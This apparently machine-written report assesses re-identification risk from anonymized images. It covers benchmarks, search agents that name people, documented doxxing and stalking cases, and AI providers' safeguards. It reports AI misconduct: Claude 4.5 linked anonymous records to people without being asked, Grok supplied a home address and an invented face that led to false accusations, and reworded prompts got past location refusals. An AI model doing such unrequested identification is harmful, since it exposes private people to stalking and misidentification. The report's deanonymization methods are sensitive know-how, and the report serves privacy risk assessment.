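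The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 87.4% on these linking tasks, and a version with 4 billion parameters scored 87.1%, so an attacker who wants to link records doesn't need a large model. GPT-5 scored 46%, mainly because it refused 45% of the tasks. When it answered, it was right 91% of the time.

Faces, fingerprints and names linked many of the invented records, and good anonymization would remove all three. *MultiPriv* is therefore most relevant when an explicit clue survives anonymization, such as a name badge in one picture and the same lanyard in another. Sun and colleagues also left out searches of outside databases, so the models never had to find a person among millions of strangers.

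### Rating a combination of clues

Working out the share of people who fit every clue takes time, and a releaser with thousands of images might prefer a risk score. Tsaprazlis and colleagues, whose clinic example appeared earlier, built a framework for this. It sorts clues into four levels:

- Level 1 identifies somebody directly, like a recognizable face or a passport number.
- Level 2 refers to a particular person or reveals something sensitive, like a full name or a medical condition.
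- Level 3 becomes identifying in combination, like age, occupation or signs of location.
- Level 4 is usually harmless, like belongings or the inside of a home.

An image's score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with more clues, but one clue from a higher level always outweighs any number from lower levels. An image with only level 3 and level 4 clues always scores below 0.514, where level 2 begins. Postal code, birth date and sex are all at level 3, so the combination that singles out 87% of Americans would score lower than a full name that thousands of people share. The researchers acknowledge that some combinations may be stronger than their formula allows. The levels are a good way to sort clues, but the score can't replace counting the people who still match them.

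Asking a chatbot whether an image is private works even less well. The researchers scored 6,736 images for 22 kinds of clue and compared the results with models' own ratings. Without guidance, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right level for 40.3% of images and usually rated them too low. With the full framework in its instructions, it reached 70.3%, but the test favored it because it had helped produce the correct answers.

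One experiment closely resembles a releaser's situation. The researchers took 100 images, most of them showing faces or official documents, and told the model to assume that every face was perfectly anonymized. The model still gave high scores to images with an identity document. But when the remaining risk came from the setting, such as a medical one, it often gave a score near zero, even when it had mentioned the sensitive details in its reasoning. Giving the model the framework reduced this error. A releaser who blurs the faces and then asks a chatbot whether the pictures are safe may therefore get false reassurance about the remaining clues.

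### From a few candidates to a name

The calculation gives only the number of people who fit the clues. To name one of them, the attacker needs a source that links the clues to names, such as a staff page, a property register, a local news story or a gallery of labelled photos. If no such source exists, someone can be the only person who fits and still remain unnamed.

This step used to be a serious obstacle. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) describes Krumm's earlier attempt to identify people by name from their location records. Only 1.2% of the recorded positions led to the right home address, and the telephone directory used for the lookup lacked many addresses. The 2026 paper replaces that single directory with an AI agent that can search the web.

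Nearly all the evidence about how well such agents find names comes from text. It is still informative about photos, because the search is much the same once a VLM has described a photo in words.

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and the researchers say these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

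In another experiment, the researchers started with a known person's LinkedIn profile and looked for that person's Hacker News account, much as a stalker or an employer might search a released dataset for a particular person. Set so that nine out of ten of its answers were correct, the system found 68.3% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. Having more accounts to search gave surprisingly little protection, and the amount of shared information mattered far more. When the researchers matched film fans across Reddit communities, they found 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

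Everyone in those matching tests had an account to find, but private people often leave much less behind. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) also tested models on people with information online. Its 822 fictional interviews were based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. The best five of 15 model configurations each named the person behind 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews.

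The hard part was getting the right person into the search results. No configuration did this for more than 53.3% of the interviews, but once the name had appeared, the agents chose it 91.2% of the time. This suggests that having little about them on the web protects people better than the agents' mistakes in choosing a name. It doesn't protect them from a town's residents or a company's staff, who don't need the web to identify them.

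Three open-weight models also named between 15% and 28% of the people without searching, using only what they had learned in training. When the right name was in the search results but an agent didn't choose it, the agent named someone else 81.6% of the time. An attacker can filter out many such mistakes by keeping only the names that the agent marked as high-confidence. For the six best-calibrated configurations, between 89% and 97% of those names were correct.

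In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with web access could identify people from old search histories that the internet company AOL had released without names. They picked 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and the agent produced ten identities that the researchers could corroborate. In one case, a specialized profession, some local institutions and a few venues each fitted many people, but public records showed only one person who fitted them all. Because the histories were hand-picked, ten out of 40 isn't a general success rate.

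Ko and colleagues also found that an agent may identify people without being asked. In 20 invented cases where the task was ordinary data analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person 16 times. A contractor who only wants an agent to summarize footage could end up with names in the summary.

Linking a person's accounts is a smaller task than finding their name, but it gives the attacker more clues to search with. Anthropic tested this with 200 simulated cases set among protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Models had to work out which WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which an analyst would need around two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview was the most accurate model and took about 11 minutes to produce its full assessment. The open-weight Kimi K3 did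 about as well on the easy and medium cases but fell behind when people had separated their accounts more carefully. The posts were machine-written and sometimes repetitive, so Anthropic treats the results as a comparison between models, not as a measure of success against real people.

In Anthropic's separate test with real Twitter posts, models that had been asked only where users lived regularly tried to identify them. One user had posted a memorial to a grandmother that included her surname, and two models each used that name to search surname or genealogy records. They found the family's metropolitan area, but their final guesses were 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

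The text results apply directly to the captions, case notes and dataset descriptions published with images. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 53 real interviews that agents had already identified. After standard software had removed names, dates and other obvious identifiers, three agents could still identify between 26 and 40 of them. Rewriting the details that together identified someone cut this to between zero and seven, while keeping about three-quarters of the information that researchers would want. A caption such as "nurse, recently moved from Porto, at her daughter's fencing final" contains no name, and ordinary redaction would leave it almost unchanged.

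### The missing end-to-end test

No published study appears to have measured the whole process of starting with a face-blurred photo of a private person, running an open-ended search, and reaching a verified name. The closest image studies gave the attacker labelled photos of the targets. Oh and colleagues used about ten per person to name people whose heads were blacked out, and Revelio, a system that reverses blurring, also relied on such photos. The web-search studies started with text, mostly about people who had chosen to be public.

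Multiplying the success rates for each step doesn't give a meaningful estimate of how often separate clues lead to a name. The best geolocation rate (23.7%), the chance of getting three attributes right (54%) and the success rate of the best search agents (48%) multiply to about 6%, but the three rates come from different people and different material, and the attribute figure covers only photos that a person could already interpret. Success at one step also makes success at the next more likely, because a photo full of readable signs helps with all of them. An attacker may also skip steps, since a company logo and a job title can lead straight to a staff page without anyone working out where the photo was taken.

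The separate results show that cheap, widely available software can carry out each step for some people, so someone releasing an image can't argue that it is safe because the attack would take an expert too long. But the results don't give the probability that a stranger could name a particular private person from one blurred photo, which depends heavily on what is online about that person.

A releaser can fill some of this gap by running a small test. Volunteers who appear in the images agree to let testers try to identify them from the anonymized versions, then confirm or reject each proposed name. The testers should record wrong names as well as right ones. The volunteers should include people with little presence online, or the test will repeat the bias of the text studies.

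### Filling in a clue inventory

For everyone else in the dataset, the releaser can list the clues and estimate how many people fit them all. Each person needs a single list covering all their images and captions. The first row is the number of people who could plausibly be in the picture, meaning residents if it shows a home, or everyone who uses the place if it shows a street. Each later row gives the share of the people *still left* who fit the next clue. If a share is uncertain, working through a high and a low estimate is better than picking a figure in the middle.

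The last column matters most. A clue only narrows the search for an attacker who can check it against something, so the releaser should work down the table separately for a stranger, an acquaintance and an organization with its own records, and skip the rows that each of them couldn't use. Here is the inventory for the woman in the green coat, with invented numbers and the levels from Tsaprazlis and colleagues:

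| Kind of clue | In this photo | Level | Share of those left | People left | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Half a pharmacy sign, a tram stop | 3 | Starting group | 40,000 | Anyone with a VLM |
| Sex and age | Woman, 30 to 39 | 3 | 1 in 16 | 2,500 | Anyone with a list of local people |
| Family | A small boy | 3 | 1 in 3 | 830 | School staff, neighbours |
| Health | A companion on crutches | 2 | 1 in 100 | 8 | Pharmacy staff, neighbours |
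| Clothing and belongings | Long green coat | 4 | 1 in 50 | Fewer than 1 | Anyone who knows her or has another photo of her |
| Time | Near midday | 3 | Not estimated | – | Anyone with the shop's camera footage |
| Work | Nothing visible | – | – | – | – |
| Captions and other images | None released | – | – | – | – |

A stranger with no local knowledge and no list of local people can use only the first row, which leaves all 40,000. A stranger with such a list can also use the second row, which cuts that to about 2,500 women. The pharmacist knows her and probably needs only the coat to identify her, even though the framework puts clothing at its most harmless level.

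## Documented cases of people and places identified from images

Stalkers, activists and police forces have all tried to use images to identify people or find their homes. These cases are only a partial substitute for an end-to-end test, because in the best-known ones nobody had edited the image before releasing it. The person shown had either posted it without giving an address or been filmed wearing a mask.

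### A reflection in a selfie

In September 2019, Tokyo police arrested a 26-year-old fan on suspicion of stalking and injuring Ena Matsuoka, a member of a Japanese pop group. She had posted selfies without saying where she lived. One showed a railway station reflected in her eye, according to The Register's *Stalker attacks Japanese pop singer* (2019), which relied on the Japanese broadcaster NHK. The man matched the reflection to a Google Street View image, waited for her and followed her home. The Associated Press (2019) noted Japanese media reports that he had also studied other pictures she shared, including some of her apartment.

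The man recognized the station himself, using Street View only for pictures to compare, and confirmed it by following the woman. The public evidence about his method is weaker because Tokyo police wouldn't discuss the details. However, an unnamed police official told the Associated Press that the case was related to the reports about images in her pupils.

The chatbots that Luo and colleagues tested six years later could rarely use reflections, so someone who checked this selfie only with a chatbot would probably have judged it safe to release. Unlike those chatbots, the man knew whose photo it was, had many more pictures of her, and was willing to stand and wait.

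A chatbot can make the same kind of search look easy. In November 2025 Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a photo of his vandalized front lawn. It showed an unusual mailbox and landscaping, but no address. Somebody on X asked Grok, the site's chatbot, where the lawn was, and Grok replied with a street address. In *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*, Wilkins compared that address with Street View, which seemed to show the same yard. By then Grok's reply had more than 1.3 million views.

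Grok may not have needed the photo. Portnoy had posted it under his own name, and the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported on his purchase of the house, so the address may have come from text. Asking Grok the same question with his name and no photo would have helped settle this.

### GeoSpy and Raven

The Boston company Graylark Technologies trained its GeoSpy software on millions of images to estimate a photo's location from details such as soil, vegetation, architecture and the distance between buildings. In *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*, published in January 2025, 404 Media reported that members of the public had used the tool for months. Many made videos marvelling at it, and some asked for help stalking particular women. The founder pushed back hard against those requests, and Graylark closed public access after 404 Media contacted him for comment. It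 now sells the tool only to businesses and governments.

A request for help doesn't show that anybody found the woman. The tool's public version may not have been precise enough to find her, since heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* says it could place photos in a city or area, but not on a street. A violent former partner could still use it to learn which city a woman had fled to.

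Graylark says it developed GeoSpy for government agencies and police, according to PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (2025). 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* reports that an official in the Los Angeles Police Department's robbery and homicide division emailed the company in October 2024 to ask for a single licence. It also reports that the tool has found the exact addresses of homes, in some cases from indoor photos with no windows.

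By October 2026, Graylark had added features for identifying homes and renamed the tool Raven, and police in Los Angeles and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office were using it. TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the company's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, searched a whole region with a photo of a washing machine and dryer. Raven picks out distinctive details in a room and looks for them in other pictures of the same property, so it can match a photo that has never been online. The text in its results came from listings on the short-term rental sites Airbnb and Vrbo. Another demonstration suggested that it also used photos from Zillow, a site for buying and renting homes.

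Raven matches images against a gallery, so it appears to work only for certain properties, presumably those with interior photos online. People who are careful about what they post may still be exposed, because a landlord or previous owner may have published pictures of the same rooms.

Heinen says the tool is meant to help investigators of human trafficking and exploitation, since traffickers can use short-term rentals. He describes a match as a lead that investigators can verify and pursue. Matches need checking because many homes have the same washing machine, and a seller's demonstrations don't show how often the tool picks the wrong house.

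Some objections concern the pictures used to build GeoSpy. Zillow told reporters that its terms forbid automated copying of its data, and Airbnb said it had safeguards against this and was reviewing the case. People who photographed a spare room to attract guests hadn't agreed to help build a police search tool. Police might also use the tool for other purposes. GeoSpy's founder shared a video about using it in relation to undocumented immigrants in Los Angeles. Restricting a tool to police doesn't rule out its use for stalking either. TechSpot notes that dozens of US police officers face accusations of using licence-plate readers to stalk women.

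### The ICE List

The ICE List is a website that names employees of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose agents often wear masks during arrests. Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, runs it with two other activists and about 200 volunteers, according to Ara, a Catalan newspaper. Skinner estimated that by September 2025 they had identified at least 20 masked agents with the help of AI.

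Ng's *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* describes how an AI tool takes screenshots from videos of arrests and generates a guess at the face under the mask. Skinner says the tool needs at least 35% of the face to be visible. Volunteers then submit the generated faces to search engines such as PimEyes, which compares a face with millions of pictures from the web and often finds a LinkedIn or Instagram profile.

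Skinner estimated that about 60% of these searches led to the wrong person's profile. If every search produced one name, 20 correct names would have come with about 30 wrong ones for the volunteers to catch. The estimate is Skinner's own, but it seems plausible given the high failure rates that Cooper and Farid later measured for AI unmasking. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Ng that face recognition is rather unreliable when the face is artificial. Police used similar methods before the activists did. A 2019 study from Georgetown University's law school found that US police departments had run altered photos and artists' sketches through face recognition.

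Volunteers check every match by another process before the site publishes a name, and Ara reports that this includes reviewing social media. Nobody outside the project has measured how many errors they miss. ICE didn't comment on whether the names were right, but said that such lists endanger its officers. Skinner replies that the site leaves out addresses and contact details, but accepts that someone else could find them with just a name.

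AI unmasking probably accounts for a minority of the names. The list already had more than 100 names when Skinner gave the figure of 20, and it includes office staff as well as field agents. Raw Story's *ICE agents out themselves on LinkedIn as Kristi Noem threatens prosecutions* reports that a January 2026 analysis by *WIRED* found the site depends heavily on what apparent employees had posted about themselves. A public LinkedIn page gives the volunteers a photo to match and a job title that can confirm the match, so a mask works much better for someone who has neither online.

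### The wrong man in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, a masked ICE agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old US citizen. Bystanders filmed the shooting. Within hours, people on X were uploading frames from the video and asking Grok to remove the agent's mask. Grok produced an invented face, which spread with the name Steve Grove.

At least two men with that name came under attack, and neither had anything to do with the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and the other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Misbar (2026), a fact-checking site, found that an X account had told its more than 155,000 followers that the publisher and the newspaper shared responsibility for the shooting.

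In *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, a PolitiFact fact-check, Tuquero (2026) reports that a shop owner woke up to find his Facebook pages full of accusations. He told reporters that he had never been to Minnesota, didn't work for ICE, never went by "Steve" and had 20 inches of hair. Meta still removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* calls the origin of the name unclear, and Tuquero notes that the shop owner resembles the generated face. Someone may have seen the face and thought of him, or may have had the name first and taken the resemblance as proof. Either way, people could compare the generated face with his profile picture, although AI had made up the lower half of that face.

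Tuquero showed that the images were fake by tracing them to a video in which the agent's face stays covered. The images were also inconsistent. In one, the man is pointing and holding a phone in one hand, while in others he is smiling or has both hands on the phone. Such inconsistencies are a useful warning sign, but several matching faces wouldn't prove that any of them was right.

News organizations instead identified the agent from officials' statements and a court record. The vice-president and the homeland security secretary both said publicly that a car had dragged the same agent the previous June. Those details matched a federal court filing that named an officer, and several outlets published the name. The government hadn't confirmed it when Tuquero wrote, but this evidence was far stronger than an AI-generated image of his face. Better masking of the video would have made no difference,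 because the decisive clue came from the officials' statements.

### State surveillance

Governments can combine images with records that activists don't have. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes state-linked groups in China, Iran and Mali that used its Claude models for surveillance. Most of the cases involve social media posts, chats and phone records, so they are only indirect evidence about identification from photos.

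Two cases come closer to identifying people and places from images. An operator who may have been a contractor for Chinese state security used Claude to profile Uyghurs in Syria and to locate particular people and businesses. Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude located them. An Iranian developer used Claude to design parts of a system that combines automatic licence-plate recognition with the interception of signals that identify mobile phones. Someone with such a system could use a readable plate in the background of a street photo to identify the driver's phone, and perhaps the phones of people nearby.

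A Chinese unit that monitors religious groups collected floor plans and exterior pictures of places of worship. Someone could compare these with a released image of worshippers to identify the building. Chinese security offices also tracked an account known for publishing protest footage from inside China, so they may see clips posted there of people who need to avoid them.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognize the same voice across different SIM cards and match people against the national biometric register. If an agency could run a video's audio from another source through such a system, it might still identify a witness by voice even if their face was blacked out.

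Anthropic could examine how these groups used its models, so its account is fairly strong evidence of that use but much weaker evidence of what happened to the people the groups were watching.

### Cheap searches and costly checks

Cases from before and after these tools suggest that the effort needed to search has fallen much more than the effort needed to check. The Chinese religious-affairs unit once had many teams of analysts but is now one office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI has made surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models.

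That may be true of governments, which were already watching dissidents, but it is less true of individuals, who can now attempt searches they couldn't have done before. For example, the people who asked Grok to unmask the agent needed no skill.

Checking a result still takes human work, as Bellingcat's investigators also found. A patient attacker will do that work, as Matsuoka's stalker did. In Minneapolis, a crowd shared the accusation without checking it, and two men who weren't in the video suffered for it.

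When more people search, false accusations can increase even if the software improves. If a thousand people try to identify someone and 990 discard their wrong answers, the other ten may still publish theirs. The risk of releasing an image therefore extends to anyone who looks like the subject or shares a name with a likely candidate.

### Why the cases can't give a rate of harm

Neither the number of known cases nor their variety shows how common this kind of harm is. A case becomes public only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to an image and tells the police or a reporter. Matsuoka's case became known after an arrest, but other victims may never learn which photo was used to find them. Failed attempts are even less visible, because a stalker who can't work out an address can't go there and commit a crime that leads to an arrest.

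News reports can't establish how often photos lead to stalking, because nobody knows what share of cases newspapers report. Suppose they have reported five stalkings that began with a photo. The total would be about 50 if they report one such case in ten, but about 50,000 if they report only one in 10,000. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many comparable photos people have published, which nobody has counted.

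The cases that become public aren't a random sample. Reporters favour famous victims and new technology, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". The company also sees only what people do with its own models.

Skinner's 60% does not measure the chance that a masked person in a video will be named, because nobody has reported how many videos the volunteers tried or how many produced no match. It is even less informative about private people with blurred faces, who may have fewer photos online and no activists looking for them.

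A single case can still show that an attack is possible, which is reason enough to add it to an attack test. After the Raven case, for example, anyone about to publish a photo of a private room should check whether the home has ever been listed for sale or rent and, if so, compare the photo with the pictures in the listing.

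## How far AI providers' safeguards reduce the risk

AI companies have safeguards meant to keep chatbots from identifying people in photos or working out where the photos were taken. These probably stop some casual attackers, especially those who ask outright for a name, but they are much weaker for locations. In the 2026 tests by Bellingcat and The Paper, chatbots from several leading companies gave precise locations for private photos. Other models run without any company's controls, so someone releasing a photo can't count on AI models refusing such requests.

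### The layers between a request and an answer

Companies can apply several safeguards to hosted models, which run on the companies' own servers. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they can add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block forbidden ones. OpenAI uses both and also searches for misuse afterward, which can lead to an account losing access. For images, a company can also train a model never to name someone from their face, or limit it to giving a coarse location, such as the city.

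Account monitoring works best against someone who sends thousands of images or asks about the same target every day. It is less likely to catch a stalker, who may need to ask only once and whose question, "Where is this?", could also come from someone sorting holiday photos.

Published safety tests provide little evidence on how models handle requests to identify people or places in anonymized images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra generally responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to forbidden requests that combined text and images. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when an account looks high-risk. But OpenAI's fixed set of prompts designed to get around refusals covers biological, violence and cybersecurity risks, not privacy. On a similar set of cybersecurity prompts, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6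 Sol, though about one in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals.

### Company rules on faces and places

The rules are stricter about faces than about places. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid building face-recognition databases without consent and identifying people biometrically in public spaces in real time. They also forbid profiling people or gathering their private information without permission, but they have no specific rule against working out where a photo was taken.

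Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans face recognition and tracking people's locations without their consent. It also bans identifying, unmasking or locating anonymous people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Whether this second ban applies depends on the user's purpose, which a model usually can't detect. Naming a face is simpler to forbid, and Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, states that Claude refuses to name people in images.

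In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4V, an early VLM, with photos of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, and reported that it could make the model refuse to identify them more than 98% of the time. This refusal matters most for famous people. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* explains that the model could recognize public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, but didn't match faces against the web as PimEyes does. An attacker with a clear photo of a private person would do better with a face search engine, which a chatbot's refusal doesn't affect.

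A model that refuses to name a face can still identify the person from a name badge, a shirt number or a staff page. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) forbids using agents for surveillance or unauthorized data collection. But in the experiment by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 usually linked anonymous records to people without being asked.

Other companies' products have also answered risky requests. xAI's Grok gave a street address for Dave Portnoy's lawn and drew a face for the masked agent in Minneapolis. In Cooper and Farid's test, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT removed the masks from photos of senators.

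Some governments can get exemptions from providers' rules. OpenAI may approve uses in law enforcement and intelligence, subject to its principles on mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with government customers. The rules can also hinder people who want to test whether images they are releasing can be re-identified. OpenAI's ban on inferring sensitive attributes has no stated exception for consenting volunteers, so anyone planning such a test should check the terms first or use an open-weight model.

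### Judging how much location to reveal

A model could refuse only when a precise answer would be inappropriate. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when that is the case. They drew on contextual integrity, a theory that judges the sharing of information by the norms of the setting it came from. A tourist posing at a landmark probably expects people to recognize the place, but a protester in the background of somebody else's picture may not.

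Their test set, VLM-GeoPrivacy, contains 1,200 photos from public collections. The researchers chose photos with something sensitive in them, such as people, a political event, personal details or a private space. For each photo, human annotators judged how recognizable the place was, why the photographer had taken the picture, and whether faces were visible. They also considered whether the people were with the photographer, and whether the photographer had probably overlooked clues to the location. They then chose the most precise answer that a model should give:

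- no location, or only something vaguer than a country, such as a continent
- the country or city
- the exact location, to within a kilometre

Two people labelled the same 200 photos and agreed well on this choice, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). However, the researchers had given them guidelines, based on privacy and human-rights law, to withhold the location of most homes, children, religious gatherings and politically sensitive events. Their agreement therefore partly reflects these shared rules, and a wider public might choose differently.

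The researchers then asked 14 models where each photo was taken and compared the precision of their answers with the human choices. The table shows the nine models for which they published detailed error rates. "Should have withheld" is the share of photos in the no-location group for which the model gave a more precise answer.

| Model | Right level | Too precise | Too vague | Should have withheld |
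|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 44.2% | 8.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 44.0% | 9.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% |
| o4-mini | 44.8% | 47.6% | 7.6% | 85.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 43.2% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 67.5% |

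The other five models, all open-weight, chose the right level for between 29.1% and 46.8% of the photos.

The best model scored only about nine points higher than a program that refused every request would have. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, reused 1,198 of the photos and counted the labels. The annotators had chosen no location for 485, country or city for 240 and the exact location for 473. A program that always refused would therefore have been right 40.5% of the time, and one that always gave an exact location 39.5%.

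Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were right almost equally often but made opposite mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 protected people much better, but its answers were too vague for 39.2% of the photos, including many where a precise answer would have been fine. Rewording a request can weaken refusals. In this study, it raised GPT-5's rate in the last column from 83.5% to more than 98%.

Many of GPT-5's "too precise" answers must have given the wrong location, because it placed only 28.7% of all the photos within a kilometre of where they were taken.

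Some of the apparent caution may also come from limited ability. GPT-4.1-mini revealed less than the larger GPT-4.1, and Yang and colleagues think smaller models withhold more because they have lower confidence in the location. If so, this protection will fade as small models get better at geolocation.

Models were somewhat more cautious when a face was visible, though less so than the annotators. Blurring a face before releasing a photo might therefore make models less cautious about locating it, by removing one of the signs that triggers their caution. The study can't show whether this happens, because its photos with and without visible faces also differed in other ways.

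The models' errors came partly from failing to apply the guidelines rather than from misunderstanding them. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the guidelines and asked it to choose the right level from a list, it was right 64.7% of the time, compared with 45.3% when it just answered the location question. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have better judgement.

### Steering a model towards the right level

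Chen and colleagues tried to close this gap in October 2026 by changing what happens inside the model. A VLM represents a photo and a question as long lists of numbers, called hidden states, while it processes them. They trained a simple program to predict the right level of precision from these numbers just before the model began its answer. The program was right for 54% to 59% of photos across four small open-weight models, whose own answers were right for only 28% to 47%.

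Their method first places the photo on a scale from "withhold" to "precise". It calculates the score

$$u=(h-\bar h)\cdot a$$

where $h$ is the hidden state for this photo and question, $\bar h$ is the average over the example photos, and $a$ is the direction in which hidden states change as the right answer becomes less precise. Two cut-off points divide the scores into the three levels. A high score means that the model should withhold the location.

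While the model writes its answer, the method then adjusts its hidden states:

$$h'=h+\begin{cases}\alpha_A v_A & \text{withhold}\\ 0 & \text{country or city}\\ \alpha_C v_C & \text{exact location}\end{cases}$$

The researchers calculated $v_A$ by subtracting the average hidden state during country- or city-level answers from the average during answers that withheld the location. They calculated $v_C$ in the same way from precise answers. The multipliers $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_C$ set the strength of each vector. Unlike a refusal, the method can therefore make an answer more precise as well as less precise.

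The table compares each model's answers before and after steering on 243 photos that the researchers had kept for testing.

| Model | Right level | Too precise | Too vague | Should have withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9 → 54.1% | 23.0 → 16.9% | 37.0 → 28.9% | 54.1 → 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3 → 58.5% | 43.6 → 30.7% | 9.1 → 10.8% | 82.7 → 54.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 38.7 → 54.3% | 40.7 → 28.0% | 20.6 → 17.7% | 83.7 → 53.1% |
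| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.0 → 54.1% | 26.2 → 18.8% | 40.8 → 27.1% | 61.7 → 33.7% |

Three of the four models became less likely to give either overly precise or overly vague answers. By contrast, simply adding a privacy policy to the model's instructions reduced Llama's overly precise answers to 23.9% but nearly doubled its overly vague ones, from 20.6% to 40.7%.

Even so, two of the steered models gave a location for more than half of the photos where they should have withheld it. When the researchers supplied the correct level instead of predicting it, the answers matched it only 65% to 74% of the time, so better predictions alone wouldn't be enough.

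Steering can also worsen answers to legitimate requests. Between 11% and 29% of answers were still too vague after steering, and Qwen3.5-4B gave overly vague answers slightly more often than before. Steering lowered scores on three general tests of image understanding by less than three percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons, and by 4.3 points in the other. Fine-tuning, which retrains part of the model on good answers, protected sensitive photos much better in two models. But InstructBLIP scored 44% on one general test after fine-tuning, compared with 75% after steering.

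Results were weaker on DoxBench, the collection of staged iPhone photos described earlier. Steering improved all four models, but they still chose the right level for only 30% to 44% of the photos. Under the researchers' mapping, withholding the location was the right choice for 65 of the 101 test photos, so a program that always refused would have scored 64%.

### The case against refusing everyone

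Refusing every request to locate a photo would also block legitimate uses. Bellingcat's investigators locate footage to check whether a video shows the place its uploader named. Human-rights groups need to do the same before they present footage as evidence, and a rescue team may have only a photo of a flooded street from someone who doesn't know the area. Even Privacy International, whose report concentrates on the risks, accepts that investigative journalism may benefit.

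A similar argument applies to naming people. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4V, it wrote that it hoped one day to help blind and low-vision people identify others as sighted people do, once it had addressed concerns about privacy and bias.

Judging each photo by its contents avoids unnecessary refusals, such as declining to identify a famous landmark because a tourist is standing in front of it. It works less well for journalists and human-rights investigators, because many of the photos they need to check show protests, homes or children. A protester's stalker and a lawyer documenting police violence at the protest could upload the same picture. The model can't tell from the image which of them sent it, and the stalker could claim to be the lawyer.

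Companies could instead check who is asking. Anthropic already lets approved users apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and a similar programme could cover people who verify footage. Established newsrooms would probably qualify easily, but a volunteer documenting abuses under a repressive government might not, and would also have to trust a foreign company with their identity.

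Refusals mostly stop people who lack the time or skill to find another tool. These include some impulsive stalkers, which is a real benefit, but also families looking for missing relatives. A reasonable compromise would be for general chatbots to give only a rough location for homes and other sensitive scenes, with more precise answers for verified investigators. People who release images would still be exposed to anyone using a different model.

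### Models that anyone can download

A hosted service's safeguards don't apply to an open-weight model that people run themselves. The classifiers, account monitoring and bans run on the company's servers, so somebody who downloads the model can run it without them. Any refusals the developer trained into the model come with the download, but users can remove them by retraining it. Chen and colleagues designed their steering method for a company whose users can't reach the model's internal workings, so a person running the model at home could switch it off.

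#### What to measure before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should measure what a determined user could do with it, rather than how politely it refuses. For anonymized images, that means testing:

- the share of new, unpublished photos it places within a kilometre, separately for homes and public places
- how well it infers private attributes and links pictures of the same person
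- whether it can name private people as well as celebrities
- how much each of these improves with web search and extra training, and with its refusals removed
- how it compares with the best open-weight model already available

In Anthropic's photo test, Claude Mythos Preview placed about 70 more photos per thousand within a kilometre of where they were taken than the open-weight Kimi K3 did. Releasing the weights of a model that good would therefore expose the locations of roughly that many more photos, but a model that only equals Kimi K3 would add little, at least by this measure.

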